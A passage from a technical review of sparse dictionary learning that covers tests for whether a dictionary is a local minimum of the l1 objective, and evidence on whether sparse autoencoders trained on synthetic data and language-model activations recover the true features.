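The test uses only the data and D, so it doesn't show whether D generated the data. In the labrador example with 100 samples, the child is never on without the parent, so the program for the true parent atom requires 0 · c = 5. This constraint has no solution, so the true dictionary fails the test. The absorbed dictionary passes because v is 0.71 for both atoms.

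Noise removes the exact zeros that the condition requires, so on noisy data practically every basis fails the test, including D*. D also fails if an algorithm returned it after stopping slightly short of a minimum. That result is correct, because D is not a minimum, but it gives no information about the nearby minimum.

Rounding small coefficients to zero can make a wrong dictionary pass the test, because zeros count in favour of D. If we round every coefficient below 0.5 to zero in the counterexample of Wang and colleagues, about 28 percent of the samples that use both true atoms gain a zero in the diagonal basis. With 2,000 samples, this spurious basis would typically pass the test, with v around 0.3.

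### Overcomplete dictionaries

When K exceeds d, one must first solve a linear program for each sample to find its code with the smallest l1 norm. The K programs above can then show that D is not a local minimum, if a value exceeds 1, but they can't confirm that it is one. Gribonval and Schnass conjecture that a value sufficiently far below 1 would be enough to confirm it, under extra assumptions that relate the sparsity of the codes to the null space.

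One can also search numerically for the dual certificate that Geng and colleagues used in their proof. The unknowns are the vectors λᵢ, one per sample. The program minimizes the largest absolute inner product between any λᵢ and an atom inactive in sample i, subject to the sign and alignment conditions. If the minimum is above 1 or no solution exists, the dictionary and codes together are not a local minimum. If the minimum is below 1, they are a local minimum, provided that every small first-order change to them makes some zero coefficient nonzero. The alignment conditions link all the samples, so the problem can't be solved separately for each atom. For d = 60 and N = 2,300, it has 138,000 unknowns.

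Neither calculation applies to the Lasso objective, whose codes do not reproduce the data exactly. For non-negative Lasso codes, Dorrell's convex-hull condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be a local minimum.

### Testing for sharpness by perturbation

In a finite sample, a spurious minimum can also occur at a small kink and pass the exact test. Suppose an algorithm applied to 2,000 samples from the counterexample returns a basis near the diagonals, and each atom passes through exactly one data point, with a coefficient of 10. The sum Σ |α_j| is about 10,600, so changing the inner product of the atoms by 0.002 moves u_k by about 21. The basis passes only if u_k is between −10 and 10, so this change always makes it fail. At the true basis, the inner product could change by about 0.3 before the condition failed.

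Wang and colleagues use this difference in robustness as a test, which they illustrate in one dimension with |x| and x². Adding a small linear term εx leaves the minimum of |x| at zero as long as |ε| is below 1, but moves the minimum of x² to −ε/2. A minimum that stays in place when a small linear term is added is therefore sharp.

A basis has K² entries, and searching all their changes jointly is a non-convex problem. Wang and colleagues split the question into K convex problems, one per atom, which are the steps of DL-BCD without the truncation. Problem k looks for the weights w_h that minimize

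Σᵢ |α_ik + Σ_h w_h α_ih| + Σ_h √((w_h − m_h)² + 1 − m_h²) · Σᵢ |α_ih|

where h runs over the other atoms and m_h is the inner product of atoms h and k. At w = 0 every square root equals 1 and the expression is the current l1 norm. For small w it changes by ⟨u_k, w⟩ + ‖Ā_kᵀw‖₁, so w = 0 is the minimum exactly when the linear program gives v ≤ 1.

Solving these problems without a perturbation is not enough to show that a dictionary is a local minimum. For example, with orthogonal atoms and two samples with codes (1, 1) and (1, −1), each problem reduces to |1 + w| + |1 − w| + 2√(w² + 1), whose minimum is at w = 0. Yet the basis is not a local minimum, because rotating both atoms by a small angle θ lowers the total l1 norm from 4 to 4 cos θ. If we replace the inner product 0 by any small ε ≠ 0, the minimum of each problem moves to w = ε. In data set A, by contrast, the minimum stays at w = 0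 for any inner product between −1/3 and 1.

The full procedure adds Gaussian noise of level ρ to every atom and computes the inner products m_h from the noisy atoms, but keeps the original codes. It then solves the K problems and records the largest squared length r of any solution w. If r is below a threshold T, it classifies the dictionary as sharp. The amount of computation grows like NK², plus a smaller K³ term. Wang and colleagues confirmed the growth in N and K² on a laptop, for up to 50 atoms and 5,000 samples.

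They tested the procedure on equal-overlap dictionaries with K = 20, s = 10 and N = 1,600. At μ = 0.20, where D* is not a minimum, r was around 1. At μ = 0.10, where D* is a sharp minimum, r was around 10⁻¹² for ρ up to about 0.35 and then jumped to about 10⁻³. Closer to the boundary, at μ = 0.18 and 0.13, r distinguished the two cases only for ρ between 0.05 and 0.1.

The range up to 0.35 doesn't fit the noise the paper describes. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each of 20 entries would change the inner products by about 0.6, while a single inner product above 0.53 breaks the condition for these settings. The values of ρ are therefore unlikely to carry over to another implementation. Wang and colleagues offer no rule for choosing ρ. If it is too large, sharp minima fail the test, and if it is too small, spurious minima at tiny kinks pass. Their theorem also requires w = 0 to survive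 every perturbation up to some size, but the procedure tries only one random draw, so it is worth repeating with several.

### Choosing among several runs

When several random starts give different dictionaries, Wang and colleagues propose keeping the one that is sharp instead of the one with the lowest objective value. Their uniqueness theorem justifies this choice.

In practice, each run has to end with an exact l1 descent, such as DL-BCD without truncation, because a Lasso solver's outputs are slightly displaced and give no exact zeros in D⁻¹x. If no output passes the test, the runs may have missed D*, D* may not be a sharp minimum, or the data may be noisy. If two different outputs pass, ρ may be too small, or the data may violate the assumptions, for example by having coefficients of ±1.

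In their experiments, Wang and colleagues apply the test only to the reference dictionary, so the results don't show how well it selects among runs. They also restrict the test to very small noise. For noisier data, they suggest looking at the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, but they don't develop this idea.

### Starting at the truth

If the data are synthetic, one can start the dictionary at D*, run the training algorithm and watch whether the atoms move. This method also works for overcomplete dictionaries, noisy data and autoencoders, where no exact test exists. Wu and Yu used it to check their boundary for bases.

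*Sparse but Wrong* applies this test to a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no l1 penalty and instead fixes the average number of active atoms by keeping only the largest activations in each batch. The data had five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each active in 40 percent of samples, so an average of two were active per sample. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. One autoencoder started at the true features but could use an average of only 1.8 atoms per sample. During training, the atoms for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature but no component of one another's features. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative. Because training began at the true features, a bad starting point cannot explain the result.

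Comparing losses can show that a dictionary is not the global minimum, but it could still be a local one. In a larger version with 50 features, 11 of them on at a time, an autoencoder restricted to 5 atoms reached a squared error of 2.73, while the true features gave 4.88 under the same restriction. The true features are therefore not the global minimum. The paper also proves that they are not a local minimum, because a strict descent direction exists whenever the allowed number of atoms is too low.

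For an l1 penalty, the experiment needs some care:

- **Encoder.** *Sparse but Wrong* sets the encoder to the transpose of the features, which gives the exact codes only because the features are orthogonal. With overlapping atoms, one should train the encoder first while the decoder stays fixed at D*. Otherwise its initial errors push the atoms away.
- **Codes.** To test the Lasso objective itself, one has to solve for the codes at every step instead of using an encoder.
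- **Penalty weight.** Some drift from shrinkage is normal. Repeating the run with smaller λ separates the cases, because a displacement caused by shrinkage alone goes to zero with λ, while the child atom of a strict hierarchy ends up fully absorbed at any small λ.
- **Starting point.** At a saddle point the gradient is zero and training can stay put, as it would for the two samples (1, 1) and (1, −1). Starting slightly away from D* and checking whether the atoms return avoids this.

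Training too briefly can make an unstable dictionary look stable. In the labrador example with λ = 0.01, the Lasso cost falls by only about 0.0005 per radian as the child atom starts to tilt. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 therefore turns the atom by only 0.3 degrees in 1,000 steps, and takes about 20,000 steps to reach 6 degrees. Stopping early can also make a good dictionary look bad, if training started elsewhere and was still moving toward D*.

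One can check whether a dictionary is a local minimum by training for longer. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) took 20 randomly initialized, l1-trained autoencoders that had not found the true features and extended their training from 200,000 to 400,000 updates. The median cosine between a true feature and its closest atom rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia treats this as evidence that the failure was not due to insufficient training, but not as proof that the autoencoders had reached a minimum.

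## Do l1-trained sparse autoencoders settle on the true features?

None of the theorems on l1 minima covers sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as people train them. SAEs depart from the theorems' setting in six ways, most of which make the true features harder to recover.

| Difference | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|
| The encoder computes the code in one pass instead of solving for the best code | Hurts when several overlapping atoms are active, though it also puts some wrong solutions out of reach |
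| Codes are non-negative | Helps when atoms overlap positively; hurts when features co-occur, because the pull between their atoms no longer cancels |
| The decoder adds a bias | Helps by loosening the local condition, but can move a feature's zero point |
| Atoms far outnumber dimensions | Hurts, because an activation vector no longer has a unique code |
| Nobody knows the number of true features | Hurts both ways: spare atoms take over combinations of features, and too few atoms have to cover several features each |
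| Features co-occur | Usually hurts, and a strict hierarchy rules out the true dictionary |

Most SAEs have too many atoms for the classical guarantees to apply. In 768 dimensions, a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has a coherence of at least 0.033. At that coherence, the guarantee for l1 minimization covers at most 15 active atoms, even when the dictionary is known. The SAEs of this size in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* use 40 active atoms.

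The encoder causes a separate problem. It multiplies the input by one direction per atom, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. If the atoms are orthogonal, this reproduces the non-negative Lasso code exactly, with the atoms as directions and −λ as the bias. But suppose there are 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, and 40 of them are active with coefficient 1. The inner product of the input with an atom is then about 1 if the atom is active and about 0 if it is inactive, with an error of about 0.23 from overlaps with the other active atoms. A threshold of 0.5 keeps 39 of the 40 active atoms but also switches on 58 inactive ones. A threshold of 0.8 switches on only one inactive atom but misses 7 or 8 active ones.

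*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* includes a synthetic experiment at this size, with coefficients of either sign. An SAE with a one-pass encoder had a squared error of 0.318. A five-pass encoder, which corrects for overlaps among the currently active atoms on each pass, reduced the error to 0.001 and raised the mean cosine between matched atoms of separately trained SAEs from 0.933 to 0.999. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the five-pass encoder reduced the error from 0.179 to 0.148, but agreement between runs fell from 0.858 to 0.797. A weak encoder therefore explains the failure on synthetic data but doesn't seem to be the main obstacle on real activations.

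### Recovery when features are extremely sparse

The SAE-specific theorems concern a different loss from the l1 objective. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Jingyi Cui and co-authors, analyses an SAE with no l1 penalty, no bias, and an encoder that uses the same weights as the decoder. The loss is the average of

‖x − D σ(Dᵀx)‖²

where σ sets negative entries to zero. The true coefficients are non-negative, and each feature is active independently with the same probability.

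Even if the SAE has the true atoms, its codes can be wrong. Suppose two features point in opposite directions and are active with coefficients 1.0 and 0.8. Their sum is 0.2 along the stronger one, so the SAE gives the codes 0.2 and 0. Cui and co-authors call the reduced value feature shrinking and the missing one feature vanishing. Three atoms in the plane at 120 degrees with coefficients (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) give the codes (0.3, 0, 0).

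This shrinking differs from the shrinkage that an l1 penalty causes, and a better encoder would only partly remove it. The three atoms sum to zero, so the coefficients (0.4, 0.2, 0) give the same point as (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) but have a smaller l1 norm. The input alone doesn't determine which coefficients generated it.

Codes are correct when only one feature is active and all inner products between different atoms are zero or negative, since every other atom's output is then zero. Cui and co-authors use this to prove that D* is an optimal dictionary in the limit where features are almost never active. The inner-product condition is very restrictive, because a d-dimensional space has room for at most 2d such directions. In 768 dimensions that is 1,536 features, while the GPT-2 autoencoder that Dorrell tested has 24,576 atoms. Cui and co-authors' synthetic experiment, with 200 features in 20 dimensions,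 also violates this condition, but it still shows the predicted trend, with each latent responding to fewer features as the features become sparser.

The paper also claims that D* is the only optimum in this limit if the SAE has as many latents as there are features. A small counterexample has four features along the positive and negative axes of a plane. Four atoms along the positive and negative diagonals reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, because for each diagonal one atom's activation is the positive part of the inner product and the other's is the negative part. The loss is therefore zero even though no atom matches a feature.

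An l1 penalty breaks this tie because, when each sample has one active feature, the true dictionary is the unique global minimum of the l1 criterion. Dropping the penalty simplifies the analysis but also removes the term that identifies the atoms.

### Reweighting the reconstruction error

Cui and co-authors trace the wrong codes to a mismatch between what the SAE reconstructs and what its users want. If e is the error in the code, the SAE loss at the true atoms is ‖D*e‖², whereas the error of interest is ‖e‖². The difference is

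eᵀ(D*ᵀD* − I)e

which is zero for orthogonal atoms. With two opposite features at 1.0 and 0.8, both codes are too small by 0.8. These errors cancel in the reconstruction, so the SAE loss is zero while the squared code error is 1.28.

Cui and co-authors propose multiplying the reconstruction error in each coordinate of x by a weight. Coordinates in which many features overlap should get smaller weights, which reduces the terms that allow errors to cancel. The true features are unknown in practice, so the method uses high variance as a sign that few features share a coordinate, and gives such coordinates more weight.

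On synthetic data, the weighted SAE had a lower code error when features were fairly dense, with about the same reconstruction error. On Pythia-160M, it raised an automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average over 12 layers. For this score, one language model describes what a latent responds to and another uses the description to predict where it fires, so the score measures how easy a latent is to describe, not whether it matches a true feature. Weights also can't restore information that the input lacks, so the opposite features in the example remain unrecoverable.

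### Spurious minima and dead latents

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow separate encoder and decoder weights, but they too analyse the reconstruction error without an l1 penalty or bias. They replace the loss by a sum over features, where each term is the error on inputs that contain that feature alone. If each of K features is active with probability p, the approximation is off by at most

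C (Kp)²

where C is the largest squared error on any input. At Kp = 1 the bound equals C and is useless, so the result is informative only when the average input has far fewer than one active feature. The bound also needs features to activate independently, which the stated assumptions leave out. Two features that always appear together never appear alone, and the approximate loss ignores them completely.

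Within a region of encoder weights where the same features switch on the same latents, the approximate loss is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder and convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder. Tang and colleagues call this piecewise biconvexity. The Lasso objective has a similar structure and also allows bad solutions.

Their example has two orthogonal features and two latents, and only the latent with the larger output may fire. One latent responds equally to both features and reconstructs each as the point halfway between them. The other latent is dead, meaning it never fires. The total squared error is 1 instead of 0, yet changing only the encoder within the region, or only the decoder, doesn't reduce it.

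Tang and colleagues call this a partial minimum, which is weaker than a local minimum because changing the encoder and decoder weights together might still lower the loss. If both latents may fire at once, setting the dead latent's encoder and decoder weights each to (ε, −ε) makes it fire slightly for one feature and reduces the error by about 2ε², so the solution is a saddle point. If only one latent may fire, the larger activation is kept and the dead latent's small one is discarded. The error then doesn't change, so gradient descent can get stuck.

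Tang and colleagues prove that if some encoder can divide the features among the latents in a given way, and at least one latent gets several features, then such a partial minimum exists for that division. To show that training gets stuck in similar ways, they trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Resetting dead latents after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss.

In an SAE, a latent that outputs zero on every input gets no gradient from the loss and stays dead. This doesn't happen with the Lasso objective, where the codes are free variables and an unused atom becomes active as soon as its inner product with some residual exceeds λ. The encoder therefore adds traps that the sparse coding problem doesn't have.

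### Testing l1 and TopK on known features

The most direct test of recovery uses synthetic data with known features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compares l1 with TopK, which has no penalty and keeps only the k largest encoder outputs. The data are activations from a small network that compresses 32 features, each active 5 percent of the time, into 8 dimensions. The network represents 22 of the features well and drops the other 10. Bal trained SAEs with 128 atoms on these activations, using three random seeds per setting, and counted a feature as recovered if some atom had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

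| Method | Active latents | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| l1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| l1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| l1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

At about four active latents, TopK recovers every well-represented feature in all three runs and l1 recovers 77 percent. At higher counts both recover features poorly, even though they reconstruct the inputs better. In 8 dimensions, 8 independent atoms can reproduce any input, so an SAE with 13 active latents can reconstruct inputs well without finding the right atoms.

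The lowest scores are no better than chance. In 8 dimensions, about 11 percent of features would have a cosine above 0.90 with at least one of 128 random atoms. In hundreds of dimensions, a random match that good almost never happens.

The comparison may also understate what l1 can do. Recovery rose with every increase in λ, up to the largest value tried. An average input contains only 1.1 of the 22 well-represented features, so even the sparsest SAEs in the table used more latents than necessary. The features were also independent, so the comparison leaves out co-occurrence and hierarchy.

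Too few active latents also cause problems, such as the mixed features found in *Sparse but Wrong*. The number of active latents therefore has to be about right, neither too high nor too low, and an l1 penalty controls it only indirectly, through λ.

### Larger synthetic tests

The benchmark by Tang and colleagues has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about 10 active per input, and SAEs with 16,000 latents. TopK recovered 84.9 percent of the features at a cosine above 0.95. An SAE with the ReLU encoder, the usual choice for l1 training, recovered none, and its average best cosine was 0.205, compared with about 0.14 for random directions. The benchmark reports one result per method, so it doesn't show how recovery changes with the penalty. It also scores encoder directions, which can differ from the atoms even in a good SAE. The failure is still much larger than in Bal's toy setting.

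TopK doesn't always recover the true features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active per input, and gives the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. Three TopK alternatives explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. None of the three alternatives has an l1 penalty, so removing the penalty doesn't guarantee recovery.

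That test is hard for any method based on sparse coding. For random atoms, l1 minimization typically finds the true code only if fewer than about d / (2 ln(K/d)) atoms are active, which is about 14 here. With 20 active, it would usually return a wrong code even if it had the true dictionary. TopK succeeded in one version of the test, so an SAE can still find the atoms.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) adds correlations and hierarchies to synthetic data on a larger scale. Its standard version has 16,384 features, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The benchmark scores recovery by the cosine between matched atoms and features, and by whether latents fire on the right inputs.

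In SAEs trained on these data, as in those trained on language models, better reconstruction doesn't reliably mean better latents. Matching pursuit, an encoder that chooses atoms one at a time, improved reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps among features, without learning the features themselves. A stronger encoder may therefore help when the data are simple and hurt when they contain many overlapping features.

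### Shrinkage in trained SAEs

Bal also measured how much the l1 penalty reduces activations. He fixed the set of active latents for 5,000 new inputs and changed only their values to minimize the reconstruction error. For the l1 SAE with λ = 0.1, the squared error fell by 91 percent and the activations rose by 22.5 percent on average. For TopK with k = 4, the error fell by 65 percent but the average activation fell by only 0.05 percent, so the TopK values were imprecise but not systematically too low.

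The bias is proportionally largest for weak activations. In the loss Bal uses, the penalty subtracts λ/2 = 0.05 from the coefficient of an isolated atom, so a coefficient of 1 shrinks by 5 percent and a coefficient of 0.1 shrinks by half. Comparing activation strengths across latents, or setting one threshold for all of them, can therefore mislead.

Several methods address shrinkage. TopK drops the l1 penalty, but it makes every input use about the same number of latents and can leave many latents dead. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. JumpReLU SAEs zero out activations below a threshold, leave larger ones unchanged, and penalize the number of active latents. One can also re-estimate the activations after ordinary l1 training, as Bal did. This corrects the values but does not change the atoms, so any tilt that shrinkage caused during training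 remains.

### A matching atom may never fire

An SAE can have an atom that points along a feature and still fail to detect the feature. In a rerun of the TopK SAE with k = 4, Bal again matched all 22 features, but for two of them the matching atom never fired on 500 inputs that contained the feature. Each of these two features points almost exactly opposite to another feature. The SAE had learned one atom for each opposite pair, and its non-negative code can respond to only one of the two directions. The matching ignored sign, so it counted both features in each pair as found.

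Bal then applied the same audit to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts that he defined with example texts. Only 7 had a matching atom, and one of those atoms never fired for its concept. A few atoms were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. Nobody knows the model's true features, so the audit relied on rough estimates of the concept directions, which may partly explain the low number of matches.

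### When two runs disagree

For real activations, researchers can at least check whether two training runs learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. With 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30 percent of their features. The usual procedure, also used in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), pairs the atoms of two SAEs one to one and counts the pairs with a cosine above 0.7.

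*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proposes calling an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. This property can be tested without knowing the true features, unlike recovery of D*.

Disagreement between runs is evidence against recovery because two atoms close to the same true feature must be close to each other. If each has a cosine of at least c with the feature, their cosine with each other is at least 2c² − 1, which is 0.805 for c = 0.95 and about 0.7 for c = 0.92. So if both runs recovered a feature with a cosine above 0.92, their atoms for that feature would count as a match. With 30 percent of atoms matched, at most about 30 percent can be features that both runs recovered this accurately.

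The remaining atoms could still be true features if the model has far more features than the SAE has latents. Two runs that each picked 131,000 of 437,000 true features at random would also share 30 percent of their atoms, and every atom in both would be correct. This explanation requires the choice of features to be largely random, but training should favour common features because they reduce the loss more.

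*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives another, partly reassuring explanation for features that fail to reappear in a new run. Together, they can still span a subspace that does reappear. In the paper's synthetic experiments, when a true feature occupied several dimensions, the SAEs recovered its subspace, though no single latent lined up with it. Different runs may then learn different atoms for the same subspace.

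### Why agreement proves less

Different training runs can agree because they share an error. In a strict hierarchy, the absorbed dictionary has a lower l1 loss than the true one, so more successful training makes runs agree on the wrong atoms. The matching criterion can also miss this error, because a fully absorbed "labrador" atom has a cosine of 0.707 with the true one and would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7.

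Small dictionaries also agree more easily across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an SAE with 15 latents, of which an average of 14 (93.3 percent) matched across five seeds. Fifteen latents can be a stable summary of the activations, but they are unlikely to be all the features a language model uses.

The comparison of l1 and TopK also shows why agreement and recovery need separate tests. Paulo and Belrose found that l1-trained SAEs were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. In the synthetic tests by Bal and by Tang and colleagues, TopK recovered more of the true features. The results don't contradict each other because the experiments used different data, but greater consistency isn't a reason to assume that l1 finds better features.

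Two SAEs can also learn similar atoms but activate them on different inputs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, the matched atoms of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had a mean cosine similarity of 0.813, but the overlap between the sets of active latents was only 0.398, where 1 means identical sets.

The paper proves that both are nearly identifiable when four conditions hold. The reconstruction must be accurate, the atoms used in the codes of any two inputs must be nearly orthogonal, the sets of active atoms must be varied enough, and the coefficients must also be varied enough. The third condition requires, among other things, that for every atom there are two inputs whose codes share only that atom. A "labrador" latent that always fires together with a "dog" latent would violate it.

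### Does splitting stop in wider dictionaries?

In wider SAEs, a feature for base64 text may split into separate features for digits, letters and encoded ASCII. If splitting continued indefinitely, the atoms would depend on the width the researcher chose, and it would be hard to call any set of them the true one. Dorrell shows that the l1 objective favours splitting until each ray of data has its own atom.

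In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that much of the splitting is temporary. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text embedding models. About 70 percent of the atoms in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match above 0.7 in every wider SAE. SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26 and 59 percent of their atoms. Principal components, a standard non-sparse alternative, shared at most 15 percent.

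The clearest example is a feature for words that start with "a". At 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88 percent of the words starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, it fired on only 24 percent of the "ab" words, because a separate "ab" latent had taken over. Using the widest SAE's atoms as stand-ins for the true features, the "ab" latent's atom was a mixture of roughly 0.85 "ab" and 0.36 "a". At still larger widths, a general "a" latent came back.

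The temporary split disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the narrower SAEs as many active latents as the widest one. Feature splitting may therefore come partly from allowing too few active latents. An SAE limited to a few active latents per input uses one fewer by merging the general feature into the specific one.

Their theory assumes that a true sparse dictionary exists and is about which features an SAE with too few latents will find. It predicts that the SAE recovers a feature if the feature's frequency exceeds, by a constant factor, the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the SAE's dictionary. If the r-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/r², the theory guarantees recovery of only about the 360 most common features for an SAE with 131,072 latents, ignoring the constant. In simulations, Peng and colleagues find that SAEs recover far more.

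The theorem requires the right number of active latents and a nearly optimal dictionary whose codes can be chosen freely. It does not cover an l1 penalty. It also applies only to dictionaries with fewer atoms than features, whereas Dorrell's limit concerns much wider ones, so the two results are compatible. For hierarchies, Peng and colleagues prove only that latents fire on the right inputs, so the child's atom may still contain part of the parent's direction.

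### Useful without exact recovery

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Many applications need no more than that. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, four SAE variants with quite different levels of agreement between runs scored almost the same, 0.906 to 0.909, at detecting known concepts in text with their latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes SAEs built from features that reappear across seeds. After tuning, the SAEs with more stable features also reconstructed the activations better, so choosing reproducible features need not worsen reconstruction.

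How much inexactness matters depends on how the SAE is used. In Bal's TopK SAE with k = 4, switching off the matching atom changed the intended feature a median of about 134 times as much as the other features. For features that shared an atom with their opposite, switching the atom off had no effect because it was never on. Setting that atom to a negative value still changed the intended feature at least 143 times as much as the others. Such an atom could therefore be useful for steering the model, but a monitor that relied on it would miss every input containing the feature.
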